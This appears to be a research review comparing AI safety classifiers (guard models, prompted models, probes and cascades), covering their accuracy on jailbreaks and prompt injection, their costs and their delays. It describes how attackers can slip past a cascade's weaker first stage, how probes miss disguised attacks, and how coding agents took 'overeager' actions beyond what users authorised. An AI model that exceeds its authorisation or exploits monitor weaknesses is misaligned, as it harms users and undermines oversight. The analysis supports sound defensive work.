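The researchers also ran each specialised system only on its main task, so most guard models for harmful content, including Qwen3Guard and WildGuard, weren't tested on the jailbreaks. The result shows that general models beat dedicated jailbreak detectors, but not that they beat every trained classifier. In Anthropic's comparison, a trained classifier stopped more jailbreaks than a larger prompted model did.

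More capable general models mostly raised fewer false alarms, but they didn't catch more attacks. The false-positive rate fell in five of six comparisons between an older or smaller model and a newer or larger one in the same family, and in three of those five the detection rate fell too. If that pattern holds, switching to the latest model will reduce false alarms more reliably than it improves detection. Of the 19 classifiers tested, 17 caught less than half of the harmful requests when the researchers drew the letters out of keyboard characters.

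The specialised detectors were clearly better at detecting prompt injection. PIGuard detected 92.1% of injections and flagged 0.3% of harmless prompts, while no general model detected more than 69.2%. But the researchers asked the general models whether the text was harmful rather than whether it contained an injection, and an order to ignore earlier instructions and write a poem isn't harmful in the usual sense. A prompt that asked about injections might narrow the gap considerably.

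### When the policy isn't the guard's own

Most of the guard models were trained to recognise roughly the harms that BELLS-O covers, so a social network's rules are a harder test. Majumdar and colleagues ran Llama Guard 4 on their Bluesky posts, first with its own list of harms and then with Bluesky's full policy in the prompt. They compared it with Llama 4 Scout, the general model Meta developed it from. The table gives results on the random posts, and the last column shows the share of the safe posts from verified organisations that each model flagged.

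| Classifier | Precision | Recall | F1 | Safe organisations' posts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4, own policy | 0.09 | 0.42 | 0.14 | 15.3% |
| Llama Guard 4, Bluesky policy | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 4.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout, Bluesky policy | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.44 | 2.0% |

The new policy clearly affected Llama Guard, which flagged far fewer of the organisations' posts, but it narrowed the gap in F1 by only about a third. The gap is more certain on the posts that Bluesky had already labelled, which include many more harmful posts. With the full policy, Llama Guard caught 61% of these harmful posts and Llama 4 caught 96%.

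Majumdar and colleagues conclude that training on a fixed list of harms makes a model hard to steer with a prompt. That is plausible, but Llama Guard also differs from Llama 4 Scout in ways that could explain part of the result. It is much smaller, and Meta trained it to check conversations with chatbots, not posts with several images.

The first Llama Guard adapted well when Inan and colleagues gave it OpenAI's categories. Those categories covered familiar harms such as violence and hate, and each needed only a short description. Bluesky's policy is much longer, and some of its distinctions, such as between rudeness and intolerance, may have no close equivalent in Llama Guard's training. A guard model that accepts a policy in its prompt may therefore be unable to follow an unfamiliar one.

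### Guard models trained to read any policy

Some newer guard models are trained to apply whatever policy the operator provides. One is gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI released in October 2025 in sizes of 20 and 120 billion parameters. It reasons about the policy and the text before giving a verdict. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), it is an open version of Safety Reasoner, an internal tool that OpenAI trained by rewarding it for matching human experts' judgements.

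OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) compares these models with general ones on an internal test and two public ones. In the internal test, a model judges each item under several policies at once and gets credit only if every verdict is right. Results on the public tests are F1 scores.

| Model | Internal test, accuracy | OpenAI's 2022 moderation set | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
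| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

The internal scores look worse than they are because an item counts as correct only if the model gets every policy right. A model that applied five policies, with an independent 86% chance of being right on each, would get all five right on only 47% of items.

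On OpenAI's internal test, the larger model scored almost 14 points higher than gpt-oss-120b, the same model without the training, and slightly higher than gpt-5-thinking. On the public tests, the gain over the untrained versions was only 2.5 to 4.2 points. The internal test uses OpenAI's own policies and labels, and the training presumably used similar ones, so another company would probably see a smaller gain than OpenAI did internally.

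In BELLS-O, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b detected fewer plainly harmful requests than the larger gpt-oss-120b, which was not trained as a classifier and had only a one-line prompt. A fairer comparison is with gpt-oss-20b, an untrained model of the same size. It gave no usable verdict on about a fifth of the requests and detected 62% of the harmful ones among the rest, while gpt-oss-safeguard-20b gave no verdict on fewer than 1% and detected 89%. For a small model, much of the benefit of training is that the model reliably produces a verdict.

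OpenAI also says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled examples can still perform better than gpt-oss-safeguard, and suggests training one for more complex risks. It gives no figures, but the claim is more credible because it goes against OpenAI's interest and OpenAI has built both kinds of classifier.

The training may have made the models easier to manipulate. In one test, a user's message tries to make the model say "access granted" against its instructions. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model resisted 73% of these attempts, down from 78% before the training, and the smaller one resisted 51%, down from 64%. OpenAI considers this less important for a model that users don't talk to directly, though the text it checks could still contain such instructions. The test used ordinary chat, so it doesn't show how often such an attack would change a verdict. An operator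 would need to test that separately.

*Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a much smaller guard model from the French company Mistral. Shieldstral has 3 billion parameters and doesn't write out any reasoning. The operator asks it a yes-or-no question about a text or image, such as whether the content promotes violence, and reads the token score for "yes".

To train it, the researchers converted public safety datasets with very different labels into questions of this form. They also had a language model rewrite harmless texts so that each broke one rule but not a closely related one. For example, a text about setting fire to a house with people asleep inside appears once with a question about violence, where the answer is yes, and once with a question about a neighbouring category, where the answer is no. A classifier that only recognises harmful text in general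 would answer one of the two questions incorrectly. The full training set has about 54 million examples.

Shieldstral and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b both averaged an F1 of 84.9% across a range of text benchmarks. On the researchers' own test of unfamiliar categories, Shieldstral scored 91.3% and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b scored 94.1%. The 91.3% is impressive for such a small model, but the test uses the same kind of paired examples as Shieldstral's training.

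It is also easier than it seems to get a high F1 score on a test like this. In the validation set used during development, the right answer was "yes" for about 62% of items, so always answering "yes" would give an F1 of 77%. Trained on public data alone, Shieldstral scored 61.1%. Adding the generated pairs raised this to 84.4%, and blending several versions of the model raised it to 88.7%. Even the blended version answered "yes" to roughly one in eight of the questions whose right answer was "no".

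False alarms were a much bigger problem on Bluesky. With the full policy in its prompt, Shieldstral flagged 34% of the random posts that Majumdar and colleagues collected, although less than 3% were harmful. Its F1 was 0.13, compared with 0.35 for the general Mistral model it was built from. On the posts that Bluesky had labelled, both scored 0.91. Most of those posts are harmful, so flagging too many lowers the score only slightly.

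This may be because Shieldstral was trained on short questions about a single concern, whereas Bluesky's policy combines nine labels with many exceptions. An operator could ask a separate question for each label, but the false alarms from all nine would add up.

### Test sets that disagree about what is harmful

These studies reach different conclusions partly because the labels in their test sets follow different policies. The clearest evidence comes from the Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025). Qwen3Guard is a family of guard models from Alibaba that can label text "controversial" as well as "safe" or "unsafe". The operator can treat controversial items as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). The table shows F1 on the requests in two public test sets.

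| Guard model | Aegis | OpenAI's 2022 moderation set |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | 91.4% | 68.8% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, loose | 76.0% | 81.3% |
| WildGuard | 89.4% | 72.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 71.5% | 79.5% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 70.3% | 82.1% |

WildGuard beats ShieldGemma by 19 points on Aegis and loses to it by 10 on OpenAI's set. These results don't show which classifier is better, because the people who labelled Aegis considered more things harmful than OpenAI's labellers did. The effect of a stricter or looser standard is clearest in the two Qwen3Guard rows, which use the same model and differ only in how they treat controversial items.

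The report's average for this model, 90.0% over seven sets of requests, uses whichever mode scored better on each set. With one mode throughout, the average is about 86%, slightly below the 87.0% of PolyGuard, a guard model that has only one mode. It isn't fair to compare the better of two scores with a competitor's only score, though having two modes is useful to an operator who knows how strict to be and can choose the right one in advance.

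The choice between strict and loose mode also affects Qwen3Guard's first place in BELLS-O. In loose mode, it would have detected 82.3% of the harmful requests, fewer than GPT-5.2 or gpt-oss-120b, instead of the 94.9% it detected in strict mode. Strict mode had no drawback there because the benchmark contains no borderline requests that it could wrongly flag.

The Qwen Team found that labels differ more between test sets for requests than for answers. The team suggests that some policies allow borderline requests on the assumption that the chatbot will answer safely, while others block them. That could also explain the odd results for Claude in BELLS-O, where Sonnet 4.6 detected 74% of harmful requests but 91% of harmful answers, and Haiku 4.5 detected 65% and 92%. These models may accept a borderline request and flag only a harmful answer to it.

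Some of BELLS-O's labels are debatable, even though the researchers tried to include only clear cases. One request labelled harmful asks how to avoid being recognised at a group sex event. A children's education service would want to block that request, but a general chatbot could reasonably answer it, so a classifier that allows it may still have understood it.

### How closely the test resembles the training data

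A guard model also does better on text that resembles its training data. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested guard models on questions about finance, medicine and law whose harm is hard to recognise without specialist knowledge. One asks how to obscure high "haircuts" in asset evaluations. A haircut is a reduction in an asset's stated value to allow for risk, so the user wants to hide how risky the assets are.

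On these questions, ShieldGemma had an F1 of 17.3%, the original Llama Guard 59.3% and WildGuard 84.4%. The researchers' own guard, ExpGuard, scored 93.3%. Trained without the specialised examples, it scored 85.3%, about the same as WildGuard. Almost all of its lead over WildGuard therefore came from those examples, which the researchers had produced in the same way as the test. On public benchmarks, ExpGuard beat WildGuard by only 1.5 points on requests.

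OpenAI's moderation tool scored 0.5%, mostly because its policy has no category for misleading investors. The ExpGuard labels are also open to dispute. One question labelled harmful asks how to guarantee a profit by placing bets with several bookmakers, a practice the researchers themselves say isn't always illegal.

Similarity to the guard models' training data probably explains much of the difference between BELLS-O and the Bluesky experiment. BELLS-O contains mostly short, plainly harmful requests to a chatbot, much like the material guard models are trained on, and almost 40% of them come from existing safety datasets. Bluesky posts are a different kind of text, judged by different rules, and the general models did better on them because they were trained on a much wider range of writing.

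Choi and colleagues did not include a prompted general model in their comparison, but they used three to label the data. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2.5-Max each reasoned about an item and chose a category, and the researchers kept the item only if at least two agreed. Authors with banking experience then checked the financial part of the test set. Their agreement with the models' labels was 0.89 for requests and 0.98 for answers, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. These scores are somewhat inflated, because the reviewers could see the existing labels and the researchers had already removed the most disputed items. Still, the results suggest that prompted general models could recognise specialised harm that most ready-made guards missed, and that a much smaller model could learn to do so from their labels.

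## Cost, delay and combining the two kinds

A prompted classifier needs no training, but its operator pays for a large model to read every conversation a second time. Sharma and colleagues published enough figures in 2025 to calculate how much this adds to the cost of running a chatbot.

### What it costs to screen one exchange

In 1,000 exchanges that Sharma and colleagues sampled from Claude.ai, the average input had 19,323 tokens and the average answer 607. The inputs are presumably so long because they include earlier turns and attached documents. With chain-of-thought, a prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 233 tokens of reasoning to check an input and about 250 to check an answer.

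Anthropic charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for Sonnet. For the smaller Haiku, Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Haiku* gives prices of $0.80 and $4. The guarded Sonnet therefore cost

$$\frac{19{,}323 \times 3 + 607 \times 15}{1{,}000{,}000} = \$0.0671$$

per exchange. The input classifier then reads the 19,323 tokens again, and the output classifier reads the 607.

| Classifiers | Reading | Writing | Total | Share of the guarded model's cost |
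|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku, trained | $0.0159 | almost nothing | $0.0159 | 24% |
| Sonnet, zero-shot | $0.0598 | almost nothing | $0.0598 | 89% |
| Sonnet, chain-of-thought | $0.0598 | $0.0072 | $0.0670 | 100% |

The first figure agrees with the 23.7% in the paper. Reasoning adds only 11 percentage points because the classifiers process about 41 input tokens for each token they generate, which more than offsets the higher price per output token.

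List prices are only a rough guide to computation. According to Willison (2024), a software developer's blog, Anthropic cut Haiku's price from $1 and $5 in December 2024, shortly before the paper came out. At the old price, the same trained classifiers would have added 30% to the cost.

The proportions have changed little since. In 2026, Anthropic listed Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 for input and $20 for output, Sonnet 5.5 at $2 and $10, and Haiku 4.5 at $1 and $5. For exchanges of the same length as before, screening Opus's traffic would add 22% to its cost with a Haiku classifier, 45% with a zero-shot Sonnet and 89% with a zero-shot Opus. Using a model to screen its own traffic still adds 89% because output still costs five times as much as input.

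### What the calculation leaves out

Providers can store a model's computation for the fixed text at the start of a prompt and reuse it, which is called caching. Sharma and colleagues' most important assumption is that cached text costs nothing, so in their estimate a prompt with 32 examples costs the same as one with none.

Anthropic charged customers $0.30 per million tokens to read Sonnet's cache, a tenth of the normal input price. If both classifiers had prompts of 32,000 tokens, reading them from the cache would add another 29 percentage points to the 89%. Storing text in the cache for five minutes costs 1.25 times the normal price, according to Anthropic, so a service with only a few messages an hour would pay more with caching than without. Caching also doesn't help with examples retrieved separately for each message, because those examples keep changing.

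The next table adds a 4,000-token policy, about the length of Bluesky's, to each Sonnet classifier. It also includes an invented short chat with 200 tokens of input and 400 of output. All figures are shares of the guarded model's cost.

| Classifiers | Average exchange | Short chat |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku, trained | 24% | 7% |
| Sonnet, zero-shot, prompt free | 89% | 28% |
| Sonnet, chain-of-thought, prompt free | 100% | 137% |
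| Sonnet, zero-shot, policy read from cache | 93% | 64% |
| Sonnet, zero-shot, policy not cached | 125% | 391% |

In a short chat, most of the guarded model's cost comes from generating text, so a classifier that only reads is relatively cheap. If the classifiers reason at the same length as before, they become expensive because they generate more text than the chatbot does. A long policy can cost far more to process than the conversation it applies to. This cost matters less now than in 2025, since Anthropic charges 2.5% to 10% of the normal input price for cached text, depending on the model.

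Screening long conversations can cost less than calculated, because the input for each new turn repeats the earlier turns, which both the guarded model and the classifier can read from a cache. If both read their whole input from the cache, at a tenth of the usual price, the zero-shot Sonnet's share would fall from 89% to 51%.

Asking the guarded model itself the question at the end of the conversation saves even more computation. Cunningham and colleagues put the extra computation at about 3% of the guarded model's when a probe reads the result. Reading the next word's probability instead should take about the same amount. How an operator runs a classifier can affect cost more than which kind it is, as Waibl and colleagues concluded about guard models.

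### How long users wait

An input classifier needn't delay the answer. The operator can start the classifier and the guarded model together, and hold back the answer's first word until the classifier has given its verdict. If the classifier is much smaller than the guarded model, it will usually finish first. However, the operator also pays for the start of answers that the classifier then blocks.

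Checking answers is harder. Suppose a model writes 60 tokens a second, so a 607-token answer takes about ten seconds. With streaming, the user starts reading almost immediately. If the classifier can only check the finished answer, the user waits those ten seconds plus the time the classifier takes to run.

The operator can check the answer in pieces instead, but then has to send a prompted classifier the conversation again for each check. Checking the average exchange after every 100 tokens takes seven calls. Even with the earlier text at a tenth of the normal price, this raises the zero-shot Sonnet's cost from 89% to about 140% of the guarded model's, not counting the surcharge for storing text in the cache. A probe avoids this by scoring each token as the guarded model produces it, while a separate classifier always runs slightly behind the model.

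The number of words a classifier writes can affect delay more than its size does. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) timed several guard models on the same graphics processor, with texts of 64 to 1,024 tokens.

| Guard model | Parameters | Time per text |
|---|---|---|
| GLiGuard | 0.3 billion | 26–73 ms |
| ShieldGemma | 27 billion | 85–314 ms |
| Qwen3Guard | 4 billion | 421–454 ms |
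| Qwen3Guard | 8 billion | 423–486 ms |

ShieldGemma is the largest of the four models, but it is faster than both versions of Qwen3Guard because it writes only "Yes" or "No", while they write several labels. GLiGuard reads the text and the list of possible labels together and scores all the labels at once, without writing anything. A prompted model that must answer quickly should give a one-word verdict, as ShieldGemma does.

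Some services can check an answer after the user has started reading it. OpenAI sometimes does this with Safety Reasoner, its internal reasoning classifier, and can still intervene if it finds a problem. This is reasonable when the operator can undo most of the harm, for example by removing a spam post or closing an account that keeps asking for scam messages. It is a poor choice when a single answer could contain instructions for a weapon, or when an AI agent is about to delete someone's files.

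Anthropic charges half price for batches of requests that don't need an immediate reply, which would cut the cost of the zero-shot Sonnet from 89% to 45%.

### Sending only suspicious cases to the expensive classifier

Most traffic is harmless, and a cheap classifier can recognise much of it. In a cascade, the cheap classifier screens everything and passes only suspicious items to an expensive one. If $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the costs of the two stages and $p$ is the share of traffic that the cheap stage passes on, the total is

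$$c = c_1 + p\,c_2$$

If a probe costs 0.1% as much as the guarded model and passes 5% of traffic to the zero-shot Sonnet, the total is 0.1% + 0.05 × 89%, or about 4.6% of the guarded model's cost. If the probe passes on 10%, the total roughly doubles to 9%.

The 0.1% figure comes from Cunningham and colleagues, who chose it as an illustration because Anthropic keeps its models' designs confidential. It is probably too high. *Constitutional Classifiers++* estimates that a probe on every layer of Google's Gemma 3 27B would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate model with 4 billion parameters. Nearly all of the cascade's computation therefore goes to the traffic that the probe passes on.

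That share should be measured in tokens rather than messages, because a long conversation gives the probe more chances to find something suspicious and costs more to check. If the 5% of exchanges that the probe passes on are twice as long as average, the second stage costs about twice what the formula gives.

A cascade can also use a cheap first-stage classifier that raises many false alarms, since each one only triggers an extra check. The operator can set a low threshold at that stage and rely on the expensive classifier to clear harmless messages.

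### Cascades at OpenAI and Anthropic

In OpenAI's cascade, small trained classifiers first pick out anything related to subjects such as biology and self-harm, and Safety Reasoner then applies a detailed policy to it. To get past the small classifiers, an attacker has to hide the subject of the conversation as well as its purpose. But on a service for biologists, a topic filter would pass nearly everything on to Safety Reasoner, so it would save little.

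In some launches, OpenAI has devoted up to 16% of its total computation to safety reasoning. That adds about 19% to the computation used for everything else, close to the 24% added by Anthropic's trained Haiku pair. OpenAI often starts a launch with stricter policies and more computation, then adjusts the policies as it learns the risks in practice.

Anthropic's newer classifiers are trained rather than prompted, but they are the best-documented example of how much compute a cascade can save. The table shows the relative compute used by the four systems in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, with the system of separate input and output classifiers set to 100.

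| System | Traffic passed on | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | – | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | – | 150 |
| Small classifier, then larger classifier | about 10% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then probe and larger classifier | about 5.5% | 3.5 |

The final system uses about 40 times less computation than the exchange classifier. The cascade accounts for only part of that saving, because switching to a newer, better-optimised exchange classifier cut computation by a factor of three on its own. In the system with two separate classifiers, the smaller one needed a third as much computation as the larger, and screening everything with it used 77% of the computation. Screening with a probe instead removes that burden. If the original pair of classifiers still added about 24% to the guarded model's computation, the final system would add roughly 1%, but Anthropic has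 changed both the classifiers and the guarded model since the 24% estimate.

When the probe passes an exchange on to the larger classifier, Anthropic also combines their scores, giving 55% of the weight to the probe and 45% to the larger classifier. The errors of these two classifiers overlap less than those of two separate language models, perhaps because the probe reads the guarded model's own activations. On about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers, the combination let through fewer attacks than either classifier alone. The researchers chose the weights for that comparison on the same test data, but equal weights did almost as well.

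### Google's probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues designed probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and their findings informed the probes that Google now uses in Gemini. They wanted to train on short prompts because training on very long ones cost 22 times as much. But Gemini accepts prompts of up to a million tokens, and probes trained on short prompts often failed on long ones.

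A probe's accuracy on long prompts depends on how it combines its scores for individual tokens. In a plain average, the many harmless tokens outweigh a short harmful request. Relying on the highest-scoring tokens finds the request, but in a long prompt some harmless tokens will also score highly. The selected probe averages the scores within each window of ten tokens and uses the highest average. The table compares these approaches on long prompts.

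| Classifier | Attacks missed | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, plain average | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Probe, weighted average | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Probe, highest-scoring tokens | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Probe, highest average over ten tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 6.1% | 0.7% |

On long prompts, the selected probe did about as well as a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, but Flash had the lower weighted error across the tests combined. According to the paper's text, a variant of this probe outperforms all the prompted models, but in the paper's results table it beats only the smallest of them, Flash-Lite.

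Kramár and colleagues then combined the selected probe with prompted Gemini models in a cascade with two thresholds. The probe clears prompts that score below the lower threshold and flags those that score above the upper one, so Gemini has to classify only the prompts in between. With Flash as the second stage, the cascade had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. Since the probe costs almost nothing, Flash did only about 2% of the work it would have done screening every prompt.

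The saving is much more certain than the gain in accuracy. The researchers drew the curve of cost against error from the test data, and the error bars on most points overlap. Sending more prompts to Gemini eventually stopped reducing the error and then increased it, so the probe was evidently right about some prompts that Gemini got wrong. Flash did better than the more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro at every level of spending.

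### The same model with two prompts

A cascade can also use a single prompted model. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that decides whether a coding agent may carry out an action, such as deleting a branch of a project, without asking the user. Simple rules first allow edits inside the user's project and actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file. All other actions go to a prompted Claude Sonnet 4.6.

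Sonnet first gives a one-word answer, following an instruction to err on the side of blocking. If it decides to block, it receives the same prompt again, but with a final instruction to reason carefully, so it can read almost all of the second prompt from the cache.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Simulated data theft missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-word verdict | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
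| One-word verdict, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The overeager actions are real cases where the agent went further than the user had authorised. Reasoning cleared about 95% of the false alarms, but also many of the dangerous actions that the one-word verdict had caught. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to the action. The test included only 52 overeager actions, so the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

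This arrangement probably saves more time than money. With the token counts from Claude.ai, the one-word check of the input would make up about 99% of the cost, because it processes the whole text at full price and only 8.5% of cases go on to the second stage. Reasoning about every case would cost only 5% more, but it would delay every case.

Anthropic also omits the agent's explanations and tool results from the classifier's prompt. This shortens the prompt and stops the agent's arguments, or instructions hidden in a web page, from leading the classifier to approve an action. Including the omitted text made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions.

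For most users, the alternative to a classifier with a 17% miss rate is to approve each action themselves. In Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among their usual requests for approval. Of these testers, 13.6% rejected the command, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers had little to lose in a test environment, so they may have been less careful than they would be with their own files.

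### What the first stage misses

A cascade misses every harmful message that its first classifier clears, because the second classifier never receives it. If a probe sends 90% of harmful messages to the second classifier, which catches 95% of those, the cascade catches 85.5%. Even a perfect second classifier would only raise that to 90%.

Attackers can exploit a cascade because they only have to fool the weaker classifier. Cunningham and colleagues found that a cascade with a probe as its first stage could cut costs to less than a tenth without a significant loss of detection, and sometimes did slightly better than the expensive classifier alone. But they warned that this might not hold against attackers who look for prompts that the first stage clears.

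Probes may work poorly on unfamiliar text. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on one set of harmful questions and one set of ordinary instructions. The probes correctly classified at least 98% of held-out items from the same sets. On two other sets of harmful requests, HarmBench and AdvBench, they detected between 0% and 43%, depending on the model and the training data.

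The researchers then examined what the probes had learned. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well on the original sets. When GPT-4o replaced the harmful part of each request but kept the sentence structure, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread", the probes still flagged 63% to 92% of the now harmless requests. Paraphrasing the harmless versions of HarmBench and AdvBench removed most of these false alarms, so the probes had apparently learned how harmful test questions are usually phrased.

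These probes were much simpler than the ones companies use. Each was trained on a single harmful dataset and used only the last token. Each also kept its default threshold, while the first stage of a cascade would use a much lower one. Anthropic's probes are trained on much more varied synthetic data. The result is strong evidence against training a probe on one public dataset, but weaker evidence against probes in general.

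Better-trained probes still miss some attacks. Google's selected probe missed many of those disguised as stories, and a cascade can catch only the missed attacks whose scores fall between its two thresholds. The best evidence for putting a probe first is Anthropic's final system, which does so and resisted red-teamers well.

An operator can test the probe separately on a large set of known attacks and have red-teamers try to get past it. This is more practical than estimating how much the probe misses by sending a random sample of cleared messages to the second-stage classifier, because very few of the sampled messages would be harmful. For example, if 1,000 of a million messages are harmful and the probe detects 90% of those, it clears 100 harmful messages, and a 1% sample of the cleared messages would contain about one of them.

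### Using a prompted model to label training data

A prompted model can also label the examples used to train a smaller classifier. The operator then pays for the large model once per training example instead of once per message. At the 2025 prices, labelling 100,000 average exchanges with Sonnet and chain-of-thought would cost about $6,700, or half that in batches. Screening with the trained Haiku would cost about 5 cents less per exchange than screening with Sonnet and chain-of-thought, so the savings would cover the $6,700 after roughly 130,000 exchanges. This estimate excludes the cost of training Haiku and checking the labels.

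This method also keeps some of the flexibility of prompting. When the policy changes, the operator can edit the prompt, have the large model relabel the stored examples and retrain the small one. This takes longer than editing a live prompt, but nobody has to label thousands of examples by hand again.

The small classifier can perform almost as well as its teacher, as the trained GPT-4.1-nano did in Mazza and Levi's experiment. It can also learn the teacher's mistakes, including any tendency to ignore parts of the policy, so people need to check a sample of the labels.

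More detailed labels don't always help much. Zaratiana and colleagues had GPT-4.1 add the category of harm and the type of jailbreak to the unsafe examples in an existing safety dataset, then trained GLiGuard on it. Flagging a prompt whenever GLiGuard predicted a category of harm raised its average F1 on prompts by only 0.7 points, from 87.0% to 87.7%. Detection improved on sets of plainly harmful prompts, but F1 fell by 4 points on OpenAI's moderation set, where false alarms increased. Average F1 on answers didn't change.

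Anthropic also tried to give its probe more information by training it on a large trained classifier's probability of harm for each exchange, instead of the "harmful" or "harmless" label from the synthetic data. The probe performed about equally well with either.

In a cascade, the expensive classifier labels only the messages that the cheap one flags, and the operator can use these labels to retrain the cheap one. This can reduce its false alarms, but the labels include no examples of the harm it misses. Those examples have to come from red-teaming, user reports or synthetic data.
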